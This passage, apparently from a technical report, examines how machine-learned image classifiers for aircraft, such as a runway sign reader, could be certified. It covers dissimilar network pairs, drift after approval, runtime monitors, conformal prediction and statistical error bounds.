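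Comparing the outputs of the mixed pair in the table also discards some correct readings. The convolutional network alone misread 42 of the 10,000 images. Adding the fully connected network reduced wrong answers to 19 but left 158 images undecided, 135 of which the convolutional network had read correctly. At one image per second, an undecided rate of 1.58 per cent would leave the sign reader without a reading about 57 times per hour of taxiing. That may be acceptable if the pilot can look at the sign, but an aircraft that taxis itself would need a fallback.

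Doran and Reif also tried separating the training data. They trained two networks of the same design, each on a different set of 30,000 images, and added their outputs. The pair classified 99.57 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 99.58 per cent for a single network of that design trained on all 60,000. The second network only made up for the accuracy lost by splitting the data, though Doran and Reif considered the approach promising. They did not report how many errors the two networks shared.

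Handwritten digits are much easier to classify than runway signs seen through an aircraft camera, and the networks were unusually small, so the exact factors may not apply to aircraft systems. But the experiment shows that two networks can share far more errors than they would if their errors were independent, even when both are more than 98 per cent accurate.

### The Runway Sign Classifier

A group led from the Technical University of Munich built a runway sign classifier and tried to meet existing aviation standards with it. The group started with a version that only informs the pilot, for which DAL D is enough.

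*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2021) explains how a network can meet the DO-178C objectives at DAL D. Engineers write the high-level requirements in ordinary language and test the network against them. The trained network takes the place of the low-level requirements, from which programmers write the code. This is reasonable because a network consists of simple arithmetic that a programmer can translate directly. DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements at DAL D, so nobody has to trace parameters to requirements or show that tests cover them.

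The argument applies only to a frozen network and does not extend to DAL C. It concerns compliance with the objectives, not how often the network errs.

The group needed DAL C for its next version, which can warn the crew or brake automatically when the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without clearance. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) added a second network and a safety monitor that compares the two. They argue that each network then needs only DAL D for the whole system to reach DAL C. The table shows how they made the networks dissimilar.

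| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, which finds and classifies signs in one stage | Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them |
| Layers in the main image-processing part | 19 | 50 |
| Source of images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |
| Programming environment | MATLAB | Python |

Different people developed the two networks. The requirements also call for different electronic hardware and for different people or groups to verify each network. None of the requirements mentions pre-trained parameters.

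Dmitriev and colleagues consider a shared data set a significant source of common errors, so they kept the two sets of images in separate repositories. They also wrote explicit requirements for the images, because the images partly define what a network does. The images had to cover three American airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and specified ranges of distance, height and sideways offset from the sign. The team tagged each image with the requirements it helped meet, and a software tool listed how many images covered each requirement. Reviewers could therefore trace the requirements to the data, though not to the network's parameters.

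The tool also made it easy to see which conditions had few images. One of its tables covers 552 images, of which 48 show snow. If both networks classified all 48 correctly, and the images were independent, each network's error rate in snow could still be as high as 6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Both data sets also follow the same list of conditions, so if the list omits a condition, such as night, both networks will lack training on it.

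In service, each network returns a label and a box around the sign. The monitor passes on the first network's output if the labels match and the boxes overlap enough. Otherwise, it marks the output as invalid. It measures overlap by intersection over union, which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Dmitriev and colleagues set the threshold at 0.32, which two boxes of equal size reach when each covers about half of the other.

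They chose this threshold to keep the system available more than 95 per cent of the time. They looked at how much the boxes overlapped on the FlightGear test images, where the average was 0.66, and set the threshold low enough to reject few outputs. The threshold controls how often the system gives no output, but not how often it outputs a wrong sign. The monitor accepts a wrong label if both networks return it in roughly the same place, and it detects no disagreement if both miss a sign.

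The second network had an average detection precision of 100 per cent on its own test images. Precision is the proportion of detections that are correct, so it does not measure how many signs a network misses. For a system that should stop an aircraft at a holding position, a missed sign is more dangerous than a false detection, but the paper does not report the proportion of signs found.

Dmitriev and colleagues then checked 23 objectives that DAL C adds. They met 14 directly and four by testing the network models instead of the final code. They justified the other five by the architecture, which combines two dissimilar networks and a monitor. Those five include tracing low-level requirements, covering them with tests, and achieving structural coverage of the code, which are the hardest objectives for a learned classifier to meet.

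This justification depends on the two networks rarely making the same mistake. The paper reports how closely their boxes agreed, but not how many images both networks got wrong. The team could have counted these images, since it ran both networks on the same FlightGear test set. A larger test set would probably be necessary too, because even if the networks shared no errors on 552 independent images, their joint error rate could still be as high as 0.54 per cent. Two networks that each err on 1 per cent of images could share half their errors and still be below that limit.

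### Credit for dissimilar channels

Dmitriev and colleagues used an established form of reasoning to reduce each network from DAL C to DAL D. If a failure condition requires two independent channels to fail, neither has to be as reliable as a channel that could cause the condition alone, so developers can build each to a lower level of assurance. The reduction is justified only to the extent that the channels are independent.

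The A320, the first civil aircraft with digital electrical flight controls, has two types of flight control computer with different processors. Each type has a control channel and a monitoring channel with different software. According to Ashmore and colleagues, Airbus developed all four programs to the most stringent standard of the time and treated dissimilarity only as an extra precaution. In one case, computers of one type took over after the air conditioning broke down and both computers of the other type failed. A batch of the type that failed contained a component that could not withstand the required temperatures.

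Boeing gave the 777 three identical flight computers, each with three dissimilar processors. Most of the dissimilarity comes from the processors and compilers rather than the software design. Ashmore and colleagues report that on an earlier project, separate software teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that they lost their independence. Littlewood and colleagues add that Boeing did not want to restrict communication between software and system engineers, because this communication helps them find errors in the requirements. Keeping teams apart can therefore make shared errors from faulty requirements more likely, while reducing other kinds of shared error.

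The guidance in DO-178C is similarly cautious. In Ashmore and colleagues' summary, developers usually can't measure how dissimilar programs are, so they normally use dissimilarity to add protection beyond what the other activities provide. Any work done before the teams separate, such as writing common requirements, can still cause common errors. Littlewood and colleagues found that the civil aviation guidelines of their time let a company claim diversity in place of some standard practices only if it demonstrated the specific benefit.

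The case for such credit is weaker for learned classifiers. Each A320 program had been through the full development process, so dissimilarity only had to protect against errors that process had missed. Neither network in the Runway Sign Classifier has a performance lower bound, so dissimilarity has to make up for that missing evidence. The monitor protects against the networks' errors only when those errors differ. The differences in simulator, architecture and developers make this more likely, but they do not show how often it happens.

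One advantage of learned classifiers is that they err often enough for engineers to measure how much their errors overlap. Suppose two networks each misread 100 of 10,000 independent test images. If their errors were independent, both would misread about one image. If engineers find one such image, they can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the joint error rate is below about 0.05 per cent. If they find 40, the limit is about 0.5 per cent. That is less than half the 1.18 per cent limit for one network, but about 50 times the 0.01 per cent they would get by multiplying the two error rates. An authority could give credit for the measured reduction without accepting that the networks are independent.

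Counting joint errors works only if they are frequent enough to appear in a test. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability required of life-critical systems, and that the subjective arguments for it aren't strong enough either. Like any test result, the count also applies only to the conditions in the test images.

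## Drift after approval, and what correcting it would take

The sign reader's three networks stay the same after approval, but airports, cameras and weather change. These changes can cause drift, which is a shift after training in the inputs, or in how they relate to the correct answers, that can lower accuracy. The approval tests cover the conditions in which the engineers collected their images, so each later change makes the results a less reliable estimate of the networks' accuracy in service.

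### Three kinds of change

In the simplest case, only the inputs change. The airline might replace the nose camera, or an airport might repaint its signs in a thinner typeface. The pictures look different, but the signs still mean the same thing.

The error can also change because some classes become more common, even if every sign looks the same. Suppose, as before, that a network errs only by missing 5 per cent of "no entry" signs. If 2 per cent of images show one, the overall error is 0.1 per cent. If the airline moves to airports with many one-way taxiways and the share rises to 10 per cent, the error rises to 0.5 per cent, although the network reads each kind of sign as well as ever. Engineers who know the error for each class can calculate this effect in advance. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) separates this effect from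 the other cause of a change in error, which is a change in the classifier's accuracy within a class.

The correct label for the same image can change too. For example, an authority might change a sign's meaning from "caution" to "stop". The network would return the same labels for the same images, but some of those labels would now be wrong. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) treats this as a change in the distribution of labels for a given input, separate from any change in the inputs. Its framework also allows for images with no single correct label, such as a sign so worn that annotators disagree about it.

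### How drift weakens a bound

The total variation distance τ, which earlier measured the mismatch between test images and service images, also measures drift. Here it compares the distribution of images and labels at approval with the distribution now. The cases that the network gets wrong form a single event, whose probability can have risen by at most τ:

err_now(h) ≤ err_test(h) + τ

If the engineers have shown an error of at most 0.1 per cent and τ is 0.05, the bound becomes 5.1 per cent. The error could rise that far if 5 per cent of images now came from a new camera and the network misread all of them. It could also stay the same or fall, because τ measures how much has changed, not whether the change affects the network's accuracy. To keep the bound at 0.2 per cent, the engineers would have to show that τ is at most 0.001, or one image in a thousand.

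Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a version for two labels that compares only the inputs and adds a separate term for any change in the correct labels. They measure distance as twice the total variation distance, so their bound in the same example would be 10.1 per cent. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a related result for trained classifiers that uses the total variation distance itself.

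Ben-David and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate this distance accurately from finite samples without knowing something about the distributions. No two camera images are identical, for example, so engineers who compared 10,000 images from last year with 10,000 from this year would find no overlap and an apparent distance of 100 per cent, even if nothing had changed. They would have to group similar images first, and the result would depend on how they did it. Grouping by brightness would not reveal a new typeface. Galibert and colleagues identified more than 15 factors that influence whether data are complete and representative, which suggests that no single grouping would reveal every change.

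Ben-David and colleagues propose a narrower measure that counts only differences that could affect the classifiers in a given family. It is based on the pair of classifiers whose rate of disagreement changes most between the old and new inputs. Engineers can estimate it without labels, but the estimate needs an allowance for sampling error that grows with the VC dimension. For a network with a VC dimension of 20 million, and a million unlabelled images from each period, the allowance is about 9,600 percentage points. The bound also includes the combined error of the best single classifier for both periods, which nobody can calculate without labels from service.

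A more practical method trains a rival network to agree with the deployed one on the test images and disagree with it as often as possible on new, unlabelled ones. If the two disagree on 0.1 per cent of test images and 3 per cent of new ones, adding the difference of 2.9 percentage points to a tested error of 0.1 per cent gives a bound of 3 per cent, before any allowance for sampling. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) derives such a bound by treating error as disagreement with the correct labels. The bound holds if the network's disagreement with the correct labels rises no more between the test images and the new ones than its disagreement with the rival does. This is plausible because the rival is trained to disagree on the new images, while the correct labels were not chosen for that purpose. But the engineers can't check it without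 the missing labels, so an authority would have to accept it as an assumption.

### A runway detector at night

Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, measured how much accuracy a detector trained on daytime images loses at night. The team, which included researchers at Airbus, trained a network on 1,000 real daytime images from 19 airports, then tested it on 200 real daytime images and 200 real nighttime images. Both test sets came from the same eight airports, none of which appeared in the training data.

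They also tried adding images from a flight simulator, half of them night scenes. The table gives average precision, a score out of 100 that rises when a detector finds more runways, fits boxes to them more closely, and makes fewer false detections.

| Training images | Score by day | Score at night |
|---|---|---|
| Real, day only | 58.60 | 15.21 |
| Simulated, day and night | 57.55 | 43.22 |
| Real and simulated together | 66.77 | 43.38 |
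| The same, trained to represent real and simulated runways alike | 67.50 | 43.75 |

The network trained only on real images scored about three quarters lower at night than by day. Both tests used the same eight airports, so harder airports are unlikely to explain the drop. Adding simulated images to the training recovered much of the loss, but even the best version scored 24 points lower at night than by day. The last method beat simple mixing by less than half a point at night, which could easily be chance with 200 images.

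These scores are not error rates, so they can't go into the formula for τ. Darkness is also easy to foresee, so the makers of a runway detector could exclude night from its operating domain, which they can't do for changes they haven't thought of.

### Detecting drift without labels

Correct labels are usually unavailable in flight, so a drift detector compares recent images with a reference set, perhaps by brightness or by the network's internal values, and raises an alarm when they differ too much. The alarm shows that the inputs have changed, but not whether accuracy has fallen. A new camera with slightly warmer colours could set it off even if the network classifies every image correctly.

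The detector can also miss a dangerous change. If one repainted sign appears in 0.1 per cent of images and the network always misreads it, the error rate doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, while 999 images in every 1,000 look the same. If only the meaning of a sign changes, the images stay the same.

The changes a check can detect also depend on what it compares. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes tests for a vision-based landing system that use 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways. The images are altered with fog, blur, noise or changed brightness at three levels of severity, while the recorded position and attitude of the aircraft stay the same. A check that the aircraft is within its permitted range of positions and attitudes therefore can't detect any of these changes, but a check on the images themselves might. A runtime monitor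 could then reject an unfamiliar image, though this would not improve the network's performance on it.

Disagreement within an ensemble gives more direct evidence, because the average error of two networks is at least half their rate of disagreement. If two networks each had an error of 0.1 per cent at approval and now disagree on 4 per cent of images, engineers know without labels that accuracy has fallen. They get no warning if snow makes both networks misread the same signs in the same way.

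Engineers can obtain labels after the flight. Chigot and colleagues labelled their real images automatically from the GPS positions of the aircraft and the runway, although they warn of errors from miscalibration and cloud. A similar method could work for taxiway signs with an accurate map of them, but an outdated map would give the wrong label for a changed sign.

### Recalibration, weighting and retraining

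The easiest correction is recalibration, which adjusts the network's scores so that, for example, labels with a score of 90 per cent are right about 90 per cent of the time. The usual method divides all the network's raw scores by one number before converting them to probabilities. Choosing that number requires recent labelled images. Recalibration does not change which label has the highest score, so the network makes as many errors as before. It helps only if the system uses the scores, perhaps to withhold a doubtful reading.

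A different adjustment can correct for a change in how often each class occurs. If "21" and "27" signs were equally common at approval, but "21" signs are now three times as common as "27" signs, the engineers multiply the score for "21" by 1.5 and the score for "27" by 0.5. An image that scored 60 per cent for "27" and 40 per cent for "21" would now get the label "21". This works only if the engineers know the new class frequencies, the scores are reliable, and the signs look the same as before.

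Importance weighting reuses old labelled images to estimate the error under new conditions. Each image gets a weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

so that images which have become more common count for more. The method assumes that the correct labels have not changed. If low sun has gone from 1 per cent of images to 40 per cent, each of the 100 low-sun images in a test set of 10,000 counts 40 times. The estimate then depends heavily on those 100 images, and by a standard rule the whole set is worth only about 610 ordinary ones.

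If the old test set contains no images of snow, reweighting it cannot show how the classifier performs in snow. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that such gaps are typical of problems with many input dimensions, and a camera image has a dimension for every pixel. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* identifies simple cases in which importance weighting fails, and proves guarantees for learning with unbounded weights if the average squared weight is finite. For images, the engineers would first have to estimate the weights, which is at least as hard as estimating τ.

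Retraining can deal with all three kinds of drift, but it needs correctly labelled images from the new conditions, and it can help much more in some conditions than in others. *FlyAwareV2* (2025) reports tests of networks that label the parts of a city scene seen from a drone, scored by the average overlap between the predicted and true areas. A network trained on simulated clear-weather images scored 48.7 per cent on real daytime images, 21.3 per cent at night and 12.9 per cent in fog. With all kinds of weather in the training set, the score rose to 38.4 per cent in fog but only to 23.4 per cent at night.

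Retraining can also make a network worse in conditions it used to handle. When Chigot and colleagues replaced half of the simulated day images with night images, the daytime score of the network trained only on simulated images fell from 59.04 to 57.55. The loss is small, but engineers who test a retrained network only in the new conditions would miss it.

### Reweighting the members as labels arrive

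Engineers can also correct an ensemble by changing how much weight each network gets, without changing the networks themselves. In the standard method, every network starts with a weight of 1. For each image, the system picks one network at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and uses its label. Once the correct label is known, the system multiplies the weight of each network that was wrong by exp(−η), where η is a small number fixed in advance.

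Regret is the number of mistakes the system makes beyond those of its best member. For N members and T labelled decisions, the best choice of η gives

expected mistakes ≤ mistakes of the best member + √((T/2) ln N)

The proof relies on the sum of the weights, which can never be smaller than the weight of the best member. That member's weight shrinks only when it errs. When the system is likely to err, most of the weight is on members that are wrong, so the sum shrinks quickly. If the system made many more mistakes than the best member, the sum would fall below that member's weight, which is impossible. None of this depends on where the images come from, so the guarantee holds under any drift.

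With three members and 10,000 labelled decisions, the regret is at most about 74 expected mistakes, and η is about 0.03. If the best network misreads 100 images, the system should misread no more than about 174. But if fog makes the best network misread 4,000, the limit rises to about 4,074. Reweighting therefore can't give the ensemble a performance lower bound, because the guarantee is relative to the best member, and nobody has established how well the best of three members will do when none has a lower bound of its own.

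Even the relative guarantee is loose by aviation standards, because 74 mistakes in 10,000 decisions is 0.74 per cent. Reducing the allowance to 0.01 per cent would take about 55 million labelled decisions. The comparison is also with the member that did best over the whole period, which may not be the best one now. If one network makes 190 fewer mistakes than another in clear weather, then misreads everything when snow starts, it would have to make 190 more mistakes than the other in the snow before their weights were equal again.

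Choosing the member at random would be awkward to certify, because the same image could produce different labels. A weighted vote avoids this, but its guarantee allows a little over twice as many mistakes as the best member makes.

A supply of correct labels is the hardest requirement to meet in flight. An aircraft with a reliable source of them could use that source instead of the networks. If labels arrive only after landing, engineers can update the weights between flights, but they are then installing a modified classifier.

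### Why the approved model stays frozen

A test result applies to the function the engineers tested. If a network kept learning in service, its parameters would soon differ from the approved ones, and the original test results would be weak evidence of its performance. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft could end up with 1,000 different networks, each shaped by the airports its aircraft had visited. Wrong labels could also make a network worse without anyone noticing.

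Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that its draft rules on trustworthy AI, published in November 2025, do not permit continuous or online learning during operations in certified environments. Learning must be offline, and updates go through a controlled and documented process. Reweighting the members of an ensemble in flight would probably fall under the same restriction, since it changes the classifier in response to data, although the statement does not mention ensembles. The rules are not yet final, and Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, describes the agency as still moving toward requirements for particular areas of aviation.

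Engineers can replace a frozen model, but they would have to repeat much of the original work. They need new test images that were not used in the retraining, and they have to test the converted network that will run on the aircraft. If they replace one member of an ensemble, they must also count again how often its errors coincide with those of the others. They then submit the change for approval, and the authority would presumably want to examine it closely if the system can brake or steer the aircraft.

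Frequent updates also increase the testing each version needs, because every version's error bound has some chance of being wrong, and those chances add up. To be 95 per cent confident that ten successive bounds all hold, the engineers would need 99.5 per cent confidence in each. For an error bound of 0.1 per cent, each version would have to classify about 5,300 independent images without a mistake, instead of 3,000.

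The engineers also need configuration control, a record of which parameters, data, software and test results belong to each version and which aircraft carry it. Without this record, nobody could tell after an incident which network had read the sign. EASA (2026), in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, lists configuration control and performance monitoring among the elements of AI assurance.

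Correcting drift takes time, and the aircraft keep flying in the meantime. The quickest safe response is often to narrow the operating domain. If an airport installs new signs, the airline can switch the sign reader off there until engineers have tested the network on the new signs. This avoids using the network on images where its accuracy is in doubt, but does not make it more accurate.

### Monitoring the fleet

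Someone has to notice drift before it can be corrected. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA gives two purposes for recording data from a learned system in operation, which are to monitor continuously whether the system is still safe and to help investigators after an incident or accident. EASA told Halldale that the draft rules would also require organisations to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations from them and keep traceable records.

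To measure the sign reader's accuracy, the engineers need a random sample of ordinary images, labelled by people who have not seen the networks' answers. Images on which the networks disagreed or the pilot overrode the system are also worth recording, because they make good training data. On their own, though, they are a misleading measure of accuracy, because they leave out the cases in which all three networks made the same mistake and the pilot did not react.

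If each of 1,000 aircraft records one random image a day, the fleet collects 3,000 in three days. If the images are independent and the system labels all of them correctly, its error rate over those days was below about 0.1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The images come from actual service, so the engineers don't have to add anything for τ. They still have to assume that conditions next week will be similar.

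If the sample is spread evenly over 30 airports, it contains about 33 images a day from each, so establishing the same bound for any one airport would take 90 days. A repainted holding-position sign could go unnoticed for much of that time unless a pilot reported it or the airport told the airline.

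## Runtime monitors, abstention and backup functions

Sampling the fleet's images might reveal a misread holding-position sign after days or weeks, which is too late for an aircraft about to taxi past it. A runtime monitor works during that encounter, checking inputs or outputs and rejecting those that appear unsafe to use. Designers who rely on monitors try to limit the harm a classifier's errors can do, rather than prove that the classifier is good. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, support this change, arguing that attention has shifted from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI" and should shift back. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) accepts that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly, and relies on the architecture around it to keep that behavior from affecting safety.

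### From the camera to the switch

In a monitored version of the sign reader, ordinary software first runs an input check on each image, confirming that the camera is working, the picture is not overexposed, and the aircraft is at one of the 30 permitted airports in daylight. The three networks then vote on a label. An output check compares the label with other information, such as the aircraft's position on an airport map. If both checks succeed, a switch passes the label on. Otherwise, it selects a backup, which could be the pilot or conventional software that brakes the aircraft.

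The standards organisation ASTM International has published this arrangement as F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which uses the term "complex function" for any component that has not been through accepted aviation practices such as DO-178C. Developers must assure the four components that surround it: an input manager that cleans and cross-checks data, a safety monitor, a switch, and a recovery function. The monitor can watch the complex function itself or only the behaviour of the larger system, such as the aircraft. The practice allows a person to act as the recovery function. ASTM wrote it for unmanned aircraft but says that it may suit parts of manned ones.

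Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to the "simplex architecture" of 1998, in which a simple, reliable controller protects the system from a complex, high-performance one. They explain that, for every condition in which the complex function operates, the practice requires a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the system safe. If the sign reader's output check needs satellite positioning, and buildings block the signal at two of the 30 airports, the engineers must add another check there or exclude those airports.

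The monitor also has to act early enough. ASTM distinguishes the bound the system must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor intervenes. Suppose the bound is the holding line before a runway. At 30 knots the aircraft needs about 20 metres to brake, and a computer that takes half a second to react adds 8 metres, so the threshold must be at least 28 metres before the line, plus an allowance for position error. If the backup is a pilot who takes three seconds to react, the minimum rises to 66 metres, plus the same allowance.

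### How much the monitor has to catch

Let e be the classifier's error rate, and let m be the share of its errors that the monitor misses. The rate of harmful errors is then

P(wrong label gets through) = e × m

Suppose the aircraft steers itself, and missing a "no entry" sign is a hazardous failure condition with a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. With two such signs per four-hour flight, the system may miss at most one sign in 5 million. If the engineers have shown that the networks miss at most 1 per cent of signs, the monitor may let through one in 50,000 of those misses. But the networks' miss rate, e, has no known upper bound, so the engineers have to assume it could be 1. The monitor then has to meet the whole target alone, letting through at most one miss in 5 million, and it needs a bound of its own.

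That bound must hold for whatever errors the classifier makes. A monitor that catches every confusion between "21" and "27" may catch no missed signs, so m can change when engineers retrain the networks or conditions change.

Measuring m on the networks' errors saves no testing either. Suppose a network misreads 100 of 10,000 test images, and the monitor catches all 100 errors. At 95 per cent confidence, m is below about 3 per cent and e is below 1.18 per cent. The product of these bounds is 0.035 per cent, but the confidence in it may be only 90 per cent. If engineers instead test the network and monitor together on 10,000 images and no wrong label gets through, they get a bound of 0.03 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. A monitor reduces the testing only if it is supported by evidence that does not depend on observing the classifier's errors, such as a proof or conventional development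 assurance.

### Patterns and assurance levels

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) compares the main ways of arranging such components. The table lists a difficulty with each arrangement when the complex function is learned.

| Pattern | How it works | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | The learned function works alone | It has to meet every safety requirement itself |
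| Active monitor | A monitor disconnects bad outputs or marks them invalid | It does not protect against loss of function |
| Backup | The function reports its own failure and a backup takes over | Learned functions have little ability to detect their own errors |
| Runtime assurance | A monitor, switch and backup surround the function | The monitor must detect every failure condition |
| Value overriding | A worst-case value replaces an output that is too uncertain | The function can be wrong with high confidence |
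| Function modification | Conventional code adjusts the output, for example by enlarging the box around an obstacle | It can't help if the function missed the obstacle |
| Input partitioning | The function handles only inputs on which it does well, and another channel handles the rest | No channel gets a lower assurance level |

For conventional software, a monitor and backup at DAL A can allow the complex function to drop to DAL C. Fenn and colleagues say that for a learned function, the monitor would have to detect all of the function's failure conditions in all operating conditions, and they are unsure whether that is feasible. Designers may also claim such a reduction only once. The Runway Sign Classifier team used two dissimilar networks and a monitor to reduce each network from DAL C to DAL D, so they could not claim a second reduction by placing this arrangement inside another monitored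 system.

Even with a DAL A monitor and backup, the learned function would need DAL C, the level at which the DO-178C objectives become difficult for a network to meet. ASTM's practice is meant for functions without any such assurance, so an applicant for a passenger aircraft could follow ASTM's architecture and still have to provide DAL C evidence for the networks.

### Checks that do not have to read the sign

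A monitor can meet the whole target most easily when the harm is easier to specify than the task. Engineers can specify exactly where a runway is, but not what a "no entry" sign looks like in pixels. A conventional program could compare the aircraft's satellite position with a map and brake if the aircraft approaches a runway without clearance. It would work the same way even if every label from the classifier were wrong. Engineers could develop it at DAL A and include the failure rates of its receiver and brakes in an ordinary fault tree.

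Nagarajan and colleagues describe a similar check that the German Aerospace Center used in its study of an unmanned cargo aircraft. If the aircraft leaves its permitted area, the system ends the flight before the aircraft can reach a populated area. Another of ASTM's examples is ground collision avoidance, in which a program predicts the aircraft's path over a terrain map and takes control if the path leads into the ground. Fenn and colleagues cite such a system and call the evidence that runtime assurance works in aviation "compelling".

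Such a check also makes the networks easier to replace, because the safety argument does not depend on which ones the aircraft carries. ASTM lists easier upgrades after certification among the benefits of its practice. But the runway check protects only against entering a runway. It would not stop the aircraft from passing a temporary sign that closes a taxiway, because the sign is not on the map. If the map contained every sign, the aircraft could use it instead of the networks. Fenn and colleagues also ask whether a learned function is needed when its backup can do everything it does.

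An independent sensor can also measure conditions known to make the classifier unreliable. For example, a visibility sensor could switch the sign reader off when visibility falls below 1,000 metres. This catches only errors whose causes the engineers have identified, so a drop of water on the camera lens in clear air would go unnoticed. Fenn and colleagues also report that the designers of a rival architecture object to using independent sensors. These designers expect the main system's perception to be better than the monitor's and would have the monitor use the main system's sensors.

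### Detectors that learn from the same images

If no physical check covers the harm, the monitor has to rely on the image or the networks' outputs. One approach is out-of-distribution detection, which is meant to flag inputs unlike the training data. For example, a detector might compare a network's internal values for a new image with those for the training images, and reject the new image if the nearest match is too far away.

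A detector like this may reject most images of snow if the training data contain none. But the 100 errors on the sign reader's test set occurred on images from the same conditions as the training data. If the detector rejects 1 per cent of ordinary images and is no more likely to reject misread ones, it will catch one of the 100 errors, and m will be 99 per cent. Misread images are probably somewhat more unusual than other images, but only testing can show by how much. Fenn and colleagues consider monitors for such errors difficult to build, because the inputs that cause them are unexpected. They add that many out-of-distribution detectors are themselves learned. If nobody has established a bound for the detector either, the engineers cannot use it to make up for the classifier's missing bound.

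Disagreement between members can also serve as a monitor. In that case, m is the share of one network's errors that the other network repeats. When Doran and Reif paired two different networks for reading handwritten digits, the other network repeated 19 of the better network's 42 errors, so m was about 45 per cent. That cuts undetected errors by about half, but a member with no performance lower bound needs a monitor with a much lower m.

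A third option is to reject labels with low scores. If the scores were calibrated and the system accepted only labels that scored at least 99.9 per cent, at most one accepted label in 1,000 would be wrong. But confirming this would take about 3,000 independent accepted images without an error, as it would for any other classifier with that error rate. Calibration on the test images is also weak evidence of calibration on unfamiliar ones, where a network can give a wrong label a high score.

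### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a network's scores into a set of possible labels, with a guarantee that does not depend on the network being accurate. The engineers first run the frozen network on n labelled calibration images that it did not train on. For each image, they calculate 1 minus the network's score for the correct label. They sort these n values and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the smallest, as the cut-off q. For a new image x, the set C(x) contains every label for which 1 minus the score is at most q. The guarantee for the correct label u is

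P(u ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

With 999 calibration images and α = 1 per cent, q is the 990th smallest value. The new image's value is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions in the combined ranking, so it has a 99 per cent probability of falling within the first 990. This requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have occurred is equally probable. Independent images from one distribution are exchangeable, but the condition fails if the calibration images come from summer and the service images from winter. Drift can also break it after approval.

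If q is 0.7, the set includes every label that scores at least 30 per cent. An image that scores 55 per cent for "27" and 40 per cent for "21" gets both labels, and the system can abstain, returning no reading. If the system acts only on sets with a single label, it acts on a wrong label for at most 1 per cent of all images, on average. This holds even for an unbounded member. A very poor network would produce large sets, so the system would abstain on most images instead of making more errors.

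However, the bound comes from the labelled calibration images, so a very small α requires many of them. For α = 10⁻⁶, the engineers need at least 999,999. With fewer, the cut-off would fall past the end of the list, and every set must contain all 20 labels.

The coverage is also only an average. If 2 per cent of images show signs at night, the sets could leave out the correct label for half of those and still meet the 99 per cent guarantee. The guarantee also does not apply separately to the images on which the system acts. If only 200 of 10,000 images produce a single label, 100 of those labels could be wrong. The average is also taken over the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn. With 999 images in each set, about one in 20 sets would give a cut-off that leaves out the correct label on more than 1.6 per cent of new images.

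### Locating the corners of a runway

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) combines calibrated uncertainty with a geometric check, for an estimation task rather than classification. A network finds the four corners of a runway in an image, and a program uses them to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation. The researchers trained the network on 10,093 images and validated it on 1,261, all cropped around the runway beforehand. The version they used to test the monitor had a mean corner error of 0.80 pixels, and the most accurate version had a mean error of 0.50.

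The network also predicts a standard deviation for each coordinate. On the validation images these predictions were close to the actual errors but slightly too small, and Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing them by about 20 per cent for safety-critical use.

The monitor adapts a method that satellite navigation receivers use to find a faulty signal. It calculates the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the predicted corners, then uses them to project the real runway corners into the image. It divides each difference between the predicted and projected coordinates by its predicted standard deviation and adds up the squares. Four corners give eight coordinates, while position and orientation have six unknowns, which leaves two extra values for detecting inconsistencies. If the predicted uncertainties are right, the sum will exceed 13.8 for one correct set of corners in 1,000.

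To test the monitor, the team shifted the predicted far end of the runway by 184 metres for every validation image, imitating a mistake the network had made. The sums for the altered predictions were clearly separate from those for the originals. But the test covered only one large, artificial fault. Even if the monitor caught all 1,261 examples and the images were independent, its miss rate for faults of that kind could still be as high as 0.24 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

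The check is also weaker when errors in the corners are correlated, as Valentin and colleagues acknowledge. If the network moves all four corners a few pixels to the left, they still form a plausible runway, seen from a slightly different direction. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the monitor can't detect the fault. The monitor also relies on the network's own estimates of uncertainty. If the network doubled all these estimates, an error that should give a sum of 40 would give 10 and pass. Conventional software at a high DAL could do the arithmetic, but one of its inputs would still come from a network with no lower bound on its performance.

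### Following a taxiway centreline

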